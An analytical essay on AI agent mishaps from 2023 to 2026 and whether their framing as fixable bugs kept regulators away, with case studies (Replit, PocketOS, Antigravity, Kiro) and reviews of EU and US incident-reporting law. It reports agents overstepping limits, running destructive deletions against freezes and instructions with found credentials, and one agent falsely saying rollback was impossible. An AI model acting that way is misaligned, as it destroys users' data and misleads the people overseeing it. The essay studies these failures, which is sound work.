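# Whether small AI agent mishaps could have led to regulation, however they were described

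## The agent mishaps of 2023 to 2026 and the question they raise

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on other systems, for example by running code or sending messages. A chatbot only returns text to the person typing, but an agent can also, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services on that person's behalf. These abilities make agents useful, but they also mean that a wrong guess can delete data.

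Between 2023 and 2026, AI agents deleted their users' databases, files and inboxes. Some developers described these losses as faults they had fixed or would soon fix, and there is no public record of a binding rule that followed. The reassuring descriptions may have kept officials from intervening, or losses of this size might never have led to a rule, however they were described.

An *agent mishap* here means an unintended harmful action by an AI agent in ordinary use, with no attacker involved and losses limited to a few people or firms. This excludes hacking by criminals who use AI and cases where agents break into outside systems during security tests, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A *fixable-bug account* is a developer's description of a mishap as an ordinary software or settings fault that a patch, a permission change or a better backup resolves.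 The term applies whether or not the description is accurate.

### How an agent destroys data with no attacker

The clearest example comes from PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, reconstructed the incident at length in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers never see. When the agent hit a credential mismatch, it chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

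The agent needed a token for that, a digital key that shows another program that a request is authorized, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed the deletion of live data. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's programming interface executed it without a confirmation step. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database on the volume, along with the backups.

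Railway's own explanation, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the same mechanics. The request was properly authenticated, so Railway's system treated it like a request from a routine deployment script. The 48-hour period for undoing a deletion applied only to deletions made in Railway's dashboard, not to those requested by a program. Abdelwahab adds that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and that it is often wrong about which system is the live one.

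Cursor's instructions to the agent prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules, but these written rules did not help much. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the real barrier must be in the token system and the code that handles deletions.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, and it produced the apology that made headlines. Live Science cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation. The "confession" is therefore weak evidence about the cause, much weaker than the token, the request and the missing confirmation step.

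### Six cases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had put a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran commands on the live database anyway and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It then output an incorrect message that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, treated the deletion purely as a fixable bug. He called it "unacceptable" and announced repairs, including an automatic separation of test and live databases "to prevent this categorically" (quoted in The Stack). NDTV reported that he also promised a refund and a postmortem.

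Google's coding agent Antigravity launched on November 18, 2025, and by the end of the month it had erased the entire D: drive of a photographer in Greece. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies him only as Tassos M. He was building a tool to sort photographs and had switched on a mode that lets the agent execute commands without asking. A command meant to clear the project's cache targeted the root of the drive instead, and it bypassed the Recycle Bin. Google told The Register that it was "actively investigating".

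Amazon disputes that its incident was an AI failure at all. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down for about 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, attributes the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people, but it was running with its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records both versions, which conflict less than they seem to because Amazon is describing the permissions and the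 Financial Times is describing what the agent did with them.

On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code deleted the online course platform DataTalks.Club, including 2.5 years of student work and the automatic snapshots. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the platform's founder Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes what happened. Grigorev had asked the agent to set up a second website on the platform's existing infrastructure. The agent advised keeping the two separate, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The file that recorded what infrastructure already existed was on an old computer, so the setup tool started building duplicates. During the clean-up, the agent loaded the old file and ran a "destroy" command, which removed the real platform. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours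 later.

That same month, an AI agent deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) in Meta's superintelligence team. Yue had told the agent, a program called OpenClaw running on a computer at home, to confirm before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, the agent lost the instruction when working on her real inbox and began deleting emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

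Accounts of PocketOS's recovery conflict. Crane wrote the post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Railway's chief executive then learned of the problem, and the company restored the data within 30 minutes, according to a later post by Crane that Good Morning America quoted. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) presents the old backup as the final outcome, yet also quotes Railway's statement that it restored the data. Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. The old backup was most likely a stopgap. The "30-hour outage" in many headlines is the time between the deletion and Crane's earlier post; the data returned two to three days after the deletion.

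| Mishap | Who bore the loss | Did the data come back? | Known cost | What the developer said | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | One user | Yes, by manual recovery | A refund, amount unpublished | "Unacceptable and should never be possible" | Replit separated test and live databases, improved rollback and began work on a planning-only mode |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | One user | No, though most files existed on another drive | None published | Google was "actively investigating" | No announced change |
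| Kiro, December 2025 | Amazon; possibly customers in one region | Service returned after about 13 hours | None published; Amazon reports no customer inquiries | User error, "not AI" | Amazon required peer review for access to live systems |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The founder and the platform's students | Yes, after 24 hours | About 10% more on the cloud bill | Anthropic had not answered Fortune's request for comment by March 18 | The founder barred agents from running infrastructure commands and added independent backups |
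| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | One user | Unknown | None published | No known statement | No announced change |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The company, its rental-firm customers and people collecting cars | Yes, after two to three days | None published; several days of manual work | No known statement from Cursor or Anthropic; Railway, the host, blamed a "rogue customer AI" | Railway made deletions by programs reversible for 48 hours |

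*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells tools for controlling agents and so has an interest in the number. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes another agent that deleted the files after mishandling a type of Windows folder link.

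Not every report was accurate. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted a fully edited season of a reality show. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) recounts that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. TV4 does not sell AI agents, so it had less reason than a developer would to say that an agent was not at fault.

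### Were the losses private and reversible?

The small-harm explanation assumes that the mishaps were small. For Replit, that is correct on both counts. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry in the incident log of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), calls the loss permanent, but the entry's text is AI-generated, and Lemkin recovered the data.

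The assumption needs qualifying in other cases. The Greek photographer's files were not recovered from the drive, and the OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) correctly calls that loss irreversible, though the photographer's habit of keeping copies softened it. Antipov reports that backups saved only part of the data in the Claude Opus 5 case. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reproduces a message in which Yue's agent said it had "bulk-trashed and archived" the mail. Trashed mail can usually be retrieved for a while, but there is no record of whether Yue retrieved it.

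PocketOS is the real exception on privacy. On the Saturday morning after the deletion, customers arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The database was restored on Sunday or Monday, too late to prevent Saturday's disruption. None of those affected had chosen to use Cursor, and most had probably never heard of it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists both consumers and businesses among those affected.

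Recovery also depended on luck. Grigorev's data survived because Amazon held a snapshot that its customer could not see. PocketOS's data survived in Railway's off-site disaster backups, but recovery was delayed. In Chandler's report, Railway's spokesperson attributed the delay largely to a support engineer who believed somebody else was already handling the ticket. If either copy had been missing, the same agent command would have done permanent damage.

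The six incidents can fairly be described as small, mostly private and mostly recoverable. Nobody was hurt, and no published cost was close to large enough to concern a finance ministry. The largest figure attached to any of these incidents is $57,000, which Crane's post gives for an earlier case in which a Cursor agent deleted a website's content system. The small-harm explanation is compatible with this weaker description, but it does not support the claim that outsiders were never affected.

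### Who called them fixable bugs

The framing explanation depends on developers having described the mishaps as fixable bugs. Replit plainly did, and Amazon attributed its mishap to a settings fault that peer review would catch. Cursor had also given such an account before the PocketOS incident. Crane quotes a Cursor team member acknowledging, in December 2025, "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" after an agent deleted files against explicit orders.

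In the remaining cases the developer said little or nothing, and someone else gave the reassuring account. After the PocketOS incident, the hosting company, Railway, wrote that the issue "can't happen moving forward". Grigorev wrote "This incident was my fault". Yue called the inbox deletion a "rookie mistake". Tassos M accepted part of the blame and put the rest on Google for building a tool without guardrails. If harmless-sounding descriptions did keep officials from intervening, victims wrote a good part of them, and they had no evident motive to shield a developer from regulation.

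Crane's post is the counterexample. In it, Crane rejects the fixable-bug reading outright and blames "an entire industry" for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards for them. Technology sites, Euronews and ABC News covered the post, so the public saw an alarming description of the PocketOS mishap first and a reassuring one some days later.

In March 2026 Amazon held an internal meeting about a run of outages. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) summarises press reports that a document for the meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The deletion is suggestive, but it is not evidence that anyone was trying to influence regulators, because the document was for Amazon's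 own staff.

### What "regulation" means, and three explanations

People who say that governments did or did not "respond" to AI incidents often mean different things. A scale of official response helps, running from the weakest level to the strongest:

1. *Public attention*: press coverage, entries in incident databases, remarks by officials.
2. *Voluntary guidance*: advice that nobody has to follow.
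3. *Restrictions on government use*: a state limits what its own offices may run, the level to which China's restrictions on OpenClaw are most relevant.
4. *Enforcement of existing law*: an agency or prosecutor applies a rule already in force, through an investigation, a fine or a lawsuit.
5. *New binding law*: a statute or regulation that compels private developers or users.
6. *International agreement*: states bind one another.

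The six mishaps reached public attention. The OECD entries don't show more than that, even though governments run the OECD, because each carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the organisation or its members. The published accounts describe private remedies: patches, a refund, restored backups and, at PocketOS, a call to lawyers.

In the claim that "no regulation followed", regulation means new binding law. The claim is based on the public record as of December 2026 and, as with any finding of absence, there may be evidence outside that record. Officials may have discussed a mishap in private, a rule in preparation may yet cite one, and a legislator may have had Replit in mind without mentioning it. The claim also doesn't rule out lower levels of response, such as an agency issuing guidance or opening an inquiry after a mishap.

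There are three competing explanations for that finding. According to the *framing explanation*, officials did not act because they accepted the fixable-bug account and so believed nothing was left to act on. Here "act" covers both enforcement and new binding law, since an official who believes a fault is gone has little reason to investigate it or legislate against it.

According to the *small-harm explanation*, the losses were too small, private and reversible to make officials act, however the mishaps were described. This too is a claim about enforcement and new binding law. Issuing guidance takes a government so little effort that a minor loss might well prompt it, and restricting government use takes more effort than guidance but less than enforcement or new law.

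The *political-conditions explanation* is that officials did not act because no agency, ready proposal or political majority was in place. It applies mainly to new binding law, which needs all three. Enforcement needs only an agency with the power to act and a law that covers the case.

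## The case that the fixable-bug account kept regulators away

People tolerate a lot of harm when they think nobody caused it. Droughts and blizzards do damage every year, and hardly anyone demands that somebody be held responsible. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson argued that the damage to plants and animals was different because it came from pollution, which people had caused and could stop.

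The political scientist Deborah Stone turned this contrast into a theory in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). A *causal story* is an account of how a harm came about and who is responsible for it. In Stone's theory, a harm becomes a policy problem only once somebody has recast it from an accident into something that people cause and can control.

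*Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in a public administration textbook, lists four kinds of story from Stone's later work. The table applies them to the deletion at PocketOS.

| Kind of story | What it claims | How it would explain PocketOS | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Bad luck; nobody is at fault | A wrong guess and a stray token happened to coincide | Nobody |
| Mechanical | The harm came from a thing with no will of its own that people designed, programmed or trained | The agent's safeguards had a defect | The developer |
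| Inadvertent | A well-meant decision had an unintended effect | Crane created a token for managing web domains without knowing that it could delete data | The customer or the hosting company |
| Intentional | Somebody knowingly caused harm | AI companies connected agents to live systems knowing that some would destroy data | A regulator, court or legislature |

One event can be explained in several of these ways. In 2018 Hawaii sent its residents a false warning of an incoming missile. A person had caused the false alarm, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system.

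A developer who admits to a bug concedes that people caused the harm and can control it, so the harm is not an accident in Stone's sense. That concession is supposed to put a harm on the agenda, which is a problem for a simple version of the framing explanation. The explanation survives because causal stories also settle who gets to make the repair. Warnement (2015), in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, quotes Stone's description of conflicts over these stories as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". Warnement adds, again from Stone, that the stories give some actors standing as "fixers". A developer who reports a bug and promises a patch claims that role, which leaves officials with a problem that has a known cause and an owner already working on it.

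Rival accounts of an event usually circulate at the same time. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2009) use the term *framing contest* for the way governments and their critics compete, after a major emergency, to interpret what happened, what caused it, who was responsible and what lessons follow. Each side is trying to escape blame and to defend or advance its policies. *Stories of Crises, Causes, and Culprits*, a chapter on blame games, points out that they also compete over whether the event counts as a crisis at all. If everyone treats a deleted database as a software maintenance problem, the argument about public responsibility never starts. But Boin and colleagues were writing about emergencies that put politicians' careers at risk. The mishap with a photographer's hard drive threatened no minister's career, so applying their idea to agent mishaps stretches it a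 long way.

### How a postmortem closes an issue

A *postmortem* is a software company's written account of what went wrong in a failure and what it has changed since. According to the framing explanation, this document is the main thing that keeps officials away, and it can have that effect even if everything in it is true.

The fixable-bug account is influential partly because access to evidence is unequal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an agent incident as the end of a chain of causes. Some lie in the system, such as its training data or the developer's standing instructions to the model. Others lie in the context, such as an ambiguous task or a tool with excessive privileges. The last cause is an error by the agent, such as misreading a request. To work out which causes mattered, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the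 system and details of the tools the agent used. Public incident databases usually lack the sensitive parts of this evidence, including the agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before acting.

Users hold some of the evidence. Crane could publish the deletion request and identify the token, and Grigorev could see the command that removed the course platform. But nearly everything they could show concerned permissions, files and settings, and neither could inspect how Anthropic had trained the model. Outsiders can therefore check a claim about a badly scoped token much more easily than one about the model's tendency to guess, which probably helps explain why so much of the discussion was about tokens.

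Developers often did not speak first, as the founders' own accounts of the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deletions show. The explanation would be stronger if developers had. Their more limited advantage is that, when they do speak, only they can say with authority what happened inside the product.

The developer then names a cause, usually a narrow one. The PocketOS deletion had several possible causes: the agent's guess, the token, the missing confirmation step and the placement of the backups. Correcting any one of these would have prevented or reduced the loss. Ezell and colleagues observe that different types of cause point to corrective action by different people, so whoever names the cause also decides who has to change. In the earlier Cursor case, a team member acknowledged a bug in one mode of the editor, so the remedy was a patch to that mode.

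A quick, confident diagnosis deserves some suspicion. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even with all the records, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the behavior. Officials are badly placed to challenge a quick, confident diagnosis. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but that the EU had not yet described how to do one.

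Once the cause is identified, the repair follows, as it did at Replit and Railway. An official who then wanted to open an inquiry would have to justify using staff time on a fault that its owner had already fixed. The inquiry matters because somebody has to write its terms of reference, and *Stories of Crises, Causes, and Culprits* points out that the wording can exclude certain actors from the investigation. Without an inquiry, the developer in effect sets those terms in its postmortem.

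The framing explanation is most convincing when applied to the series of mishaps rather than to any single one. Replit's repair in July 2025 protected Replit's customers but did nothing for people using Google's Antigravity, which erased a drive that November, or for PocketOS the following April. Each company could truthfully report that it had dealt with its own fault while agents elsewhere went on deleting live data. Six separate bugs can be patched separately, but a single failure that keeps recurring across an industry is a much better argument for a common rule. A postmortem about one product gives officials no reason to see the incidents as a recurring failure.

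### How permissions and backups move the fault to the user

Amazon's reply about Kiro is the clearest case of a developer blaming whoever was operating the tool. An agent's permissions determine which actions it can take, but they don't explain why it took one rather than another.

Talk of backups shifts attention in a similar way. A missing backup explains why the data was not recovered, but not why an agent deleted it. Yet "keep better backups" is sound advice, and a user who has just lost everything can hardly dispute it. Once the discussion turns to the user's precautions, the loss looks like a private matter between a customer and a supplier, and a regulator has little reason to get involved.

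Companies facing criticism over other AI systems have also pointed to their customers or suppliers. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that made far more errors than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer noted that customers had been able to tailor the model to their own practice. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles.

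Richards and colleagues note that people typically blame the human operator after a crash involving a self-driving system, even when that person had little control over it. But after crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, some journalists asked why Tesla was allowed to sell an unfinished system at all. This suggests that people stop accepting a reassuring account when the victim is a public service and the same failure keeps happening. Agent mishaps also kept happening, but their victims were not public services.

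Not every appeal to permissions was an evasion, since the PocketOS token really was too powerful and users volunteered much of the blame themselves. The framing explanation is compatible with this because it concerns the effect of a description, not the motive behind it, but it then can't suggest that developers engineered the outcome.

### How often developers answer for AI harms

Richards and colleagues also measured how often AI developers and *deployers*, the organizations or people that put a system to use, respond to incidents. They analyzed the AI Incident Database as of March 10, 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, mostly from the press. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from a developer or deployer. The tag appeared on 163 reports, covering 48 incidents.

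Richards and colleagues found that most of the tags were wrong and that only 5 of the 163 reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The others recorded remarks made in response to journalists or regulators, or the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators. The official statements included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016, and Google's acknowledgment that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images. These statements promised improvement without saying what the company had learned or would do differently. Replit's list of specific repairs was unusually informative by comparison.

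This result counts against the framing explanation, because if developers seldom volunteer any account, their accounts cannot be the usual reason that officials stay away. Responses were scarcest in the arrangement most like PocketOS, where one company's product runs on another company's language model. Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies in cases where other businesses had deployed their models.

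Other figures are more favorable to this case. Incidents in which one organization had both built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Those in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with responses. Most involved *deepfakes*, fabricated images, video or audio of real people. One concerned fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023. Parents organized, the police investigated, and one of the students lobbied in Washington with her mother. The state committed to drafting new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images.

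Richards and colleagues attribute the strength of that reaction to the victims' lack of recourse. Under the framing explanation, the absence of a company to announce a patch would also have mattered. Both readings are plausible, but Westfield also differs from a deleted database in almost every other respect. The victims were children, the harm was sexual, and other people had inflicted it deliberately, so the small-harm explanation accounts for the outcome equally well. Because the responses in those incidents came from the people affected and from lawmakers, the 29% figure measures demand for action rather than willingness to accept responsibility.

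The response also seemed to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft responded to the harm to Tay's users with a blog post, but when another incident harmed an organization, it opened an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues call their evidence on this point tentative. Their sample relies heavily on English-language news and a few prolific contributors, and it ends four months before the Replit deletion.

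### Whether the description changes opinion

Stone's theory implies that people who hear different stories about the same harm will support different policies. In *Individual Interpretation Matters*, Adams (2012) tested this with 778 college students and a land-use dispute in Montana, a subject unrelated to AI. For each side of the dispute, Adams wrote one text presenting the harm as intentional and one presenting it as inadvertent. Each student read one of these four texts or a control text, assigned at random, and answered questions about the policy before and after.

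The texts about intentional harm strongly influenced the students' policy preferences. The texts about inadvertent harm mainly influenced students who had started on the opposing side. If the same holds for AI, "the company knew this would happen" should win more support for regulation than "a setting was wrong", though the milder story would still have some effect. An equivalent experiment on agents would describe the same nine-second deletion to everyone, vary only the label (bug, loss of control or security breach), and measure support for a binding rule.

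A shift in public opinion would lead to regulation only if officials acted on it. Adams cites Burstein's review of thirty prominent works, which found that public opinion affected policy about three-quarters of the time. Burstein also argued that governments are most likely to follow opinion on issues that matter to the public. Lost reservations at a few car rental firms are unlikely to matter enough, so even a large effect in a survey might not change policy.

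### What the framing explanation predicts, and the main objection

If the framing explanation is right, a small harm should draw enforcement or new binding law once people describe it as something other than a bug. The small-harm explanation predicts that the description would make no difference. The PocketOS incident could be described in two other ways that are about as accurate as "the token had too many permissions". It could be called a loss of control, because an AI system ignored its instructions, used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and destroyed a company's records. It could also be called a security breach, because an unauthorized actor found a key, entered a live system, and wiped the data along with the backups.

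Many governments already have agencies and reporting duties for security breaches, so a faster response to a mishap described as a "breach" might be due more to those arrangements than to the word. Describing the mishap as a loss of control is a better test of the effect of wording, because fewer offices exist to receive such a report.

The main objection to the framing explanation, however, is that alarming descriptions were also common. They included Crane's widely covered post and headlines about the agent's confession. Officials could read all of this, yet according to the public record they adopted no binding rule. If reassuring descriptions were the only reason they didn't regulate, it is hard to see why the alarming ones had no effect.

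The best reply is that an alarming story leads to regulation only if it calls for action by a public authority. Much of the coverage blamed the agent and reported its apology, but nobody can fine an agent or call it to testify. In Stone's terms, a story about a machine with no will of its own is mechanical, however sinister the machine's output sounds. Crane came closer to a story that called for regulation by blaming the companies, but still looked to tokens and deletion code for the remedy. A reader who accepted all of this could reasonably conclude that Railway needed to change its software, and Railway did. On this view, the alarming and reassuring accounts led to the same remedy, and neither gave a public authority anything to do.

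The reply explains why headlines were not enough, but the framing explanation still needs evidence, missing from the six cases, that officials considered a mishap and dropped it because they believed the fault was gone. An agency memo closing a question about Replit on those grounds would count. Without such evidence, the only sign that the reassuring account prevailed is that officials did nothing, which is what the framing explanation is supposed to explain.

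## The case that the harms were too small to move anyone

In its strongest form, the small-harm explanation holds that a deleted database was never likely to prompt a new rule, whether or not officials had heard or believed the fixable-bug account. Such a loss lacks the features that usually put an event on the political agenda, contracts already deal with most of it, and legislators had set the thresholds in the relevant laws well above it.

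### Birkland's criteria for a focusing event

A *focusing event* is a visibly harmful event that raises an issue on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland gave it measurable criteria in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, restates those criteria. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, and the harm must fall, or be liable to fall, on a definable area or "community of interest". Policymakers and the public must learn of it almost simultaneously. Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

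| Criterion | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Relatively rare | Mostly; it was an early case | Less so; Crane's post lists several earlier deletions by Cursor agents |
| Harmful, or a sign of future harm | Slight harm; arguably a sign of worse | Modest harm that reached outsiders; arguably a sign of worse |
| Concentrated on an area or community | No; one user | Partly; rental firms across the United States |
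| Public and policymakers learn of it together | The public did; no record that policymakers did | The same, with a large audience |

PocketOS comes closer than Replit, mainly because it harmed a group of businesses and many people heard about it. Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds* reports an audience of about 6.5 million on X, but that is weak evidence that policymakers noticed. DeLeo and colleagues measured official attention to disease outbreaks by counting mentions in the Congressional Record. Doing the same for Replit and PocketOS would be an easy way to check whether either mishap reached Congress.

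Deletions have also become less newsworthy with each repetition. Another agent, asked to renumber pages, erased a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. But repetition can also help the case for new policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that opportunities for new policy come from accumulated experience and rarely from one-off events. Many small mishaps could then matter as an *indicator*, a statistic that documents a problem, even if none of them is a focusing event.

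The size of a harm is harder to separate from its description than the small-harm explanation implies. Birkland's criterion of harm includes events that only reveal possible future harm, so a nearly harmless event can meet it, and what an event reveals depends on how people describe it. If people describe the PocketOS deletion as the result of a badly scoped token, the lesson is that other Railway customers should check their tokens, but if they describe it as an agent overriding its instructions, the lesson is that the same thing could happen at a hospital. DeLeo and colleagues list framing among the conditions that make an event more influential, along with suddenness, severity and existing institutions.

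Severity still counts for a lot. DeLeo and colleagues give two examples of events that changed policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, changed aviation security worldwide. No agent mishap has come close to either in severity. However, the criteria don't rank events by damage alone. The same paper concludes that COVID-19, which had killed over two million people by then, did not meet the classic definition, partly because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. An event that scores low is unlikely to set the agenda the way a disaster does, but the underlying problem may still be important.

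Some researchers think officials *should* discount cases like PocketOS. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends automated tools that flag incidents the media overrepresent, such as "viral but low-severity cases". But it also recommends immediately investigating any type of incident that is growing rapidly. An official who followed both recommendations would ignore Crane's post but track the number of deletions.

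### Why such losses stay between customer and supplier

When a supplier's product costs a customer money, governments usually leave the two of them to sort it out. The customer knows who the supplier is, has evidence of the loss, and has a reason to claim. The two can also agree in advance who bears which risk and set the price accordingly. In the United States, the *economic loss rule* also favors settling these disputes by contract. Under it, a business that has suffered only financial loss from a defective product generally has to rely on its contract and can't sue for negligence. A refund or an insurance payment then ends the matter without any official having to establish what happened.

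In the PocketOS case, a driver whose booking had vanished had a contract with the rental firm, which had one with PocketOS, which was a customer of both Cursor and Railway. In principle each could seek compensation from the next, and Crane did contact lawyers. The law firm HSF Kramer, writing about the Hugging Face intrusion, notes that an AI agent is not a legal person, so civil liability has to fall on the people and organizations around it. In its view, familiar principles of duty, breach and causation can handle most such claims. It also advises companies that deploy agents to check whether their contracts and insurance account for damage that an agent does to a third party, which suggests that many haven't.

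This arrangement works less well than it sounds. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at roughly what the customer has paid over the past year, and a year's subscription to a code editor costs far less than a rental business earns on a Saturday. The drivers at the counter lost perhaps an hour or two each, and nobody sues over that. Private law is reasonably good at moving one large loss between two companies but bad at handling small losses spread over many people, which is partly why consumer-protection law exists.

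### The thresholds in current law

When a Replit agent deleted Lemkin's data in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted duties to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). More such duties exist now, and almost all apply only above a threshold of harm.

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident*. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

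- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027, for systems the Act lists by use, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement gave August 2026 as its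 starting date. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little to apply to until the end of 2027.

A separate duty in Article 55 already requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. HSF Kramer notes that the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026.

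California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of *critical safety incident*, according to Sidhu and colleagues: theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights that causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"; and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

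New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version required harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version adopts California's definition instead.

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, is not specific to AI. Under it, an incident is *significant* if it has caused or could cause severe disruption of a company's services, financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. For cloud and other digital providers, a 2024 regulation sets the threshold for financial loss at €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Companies must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

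The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. Under a test Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury" to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

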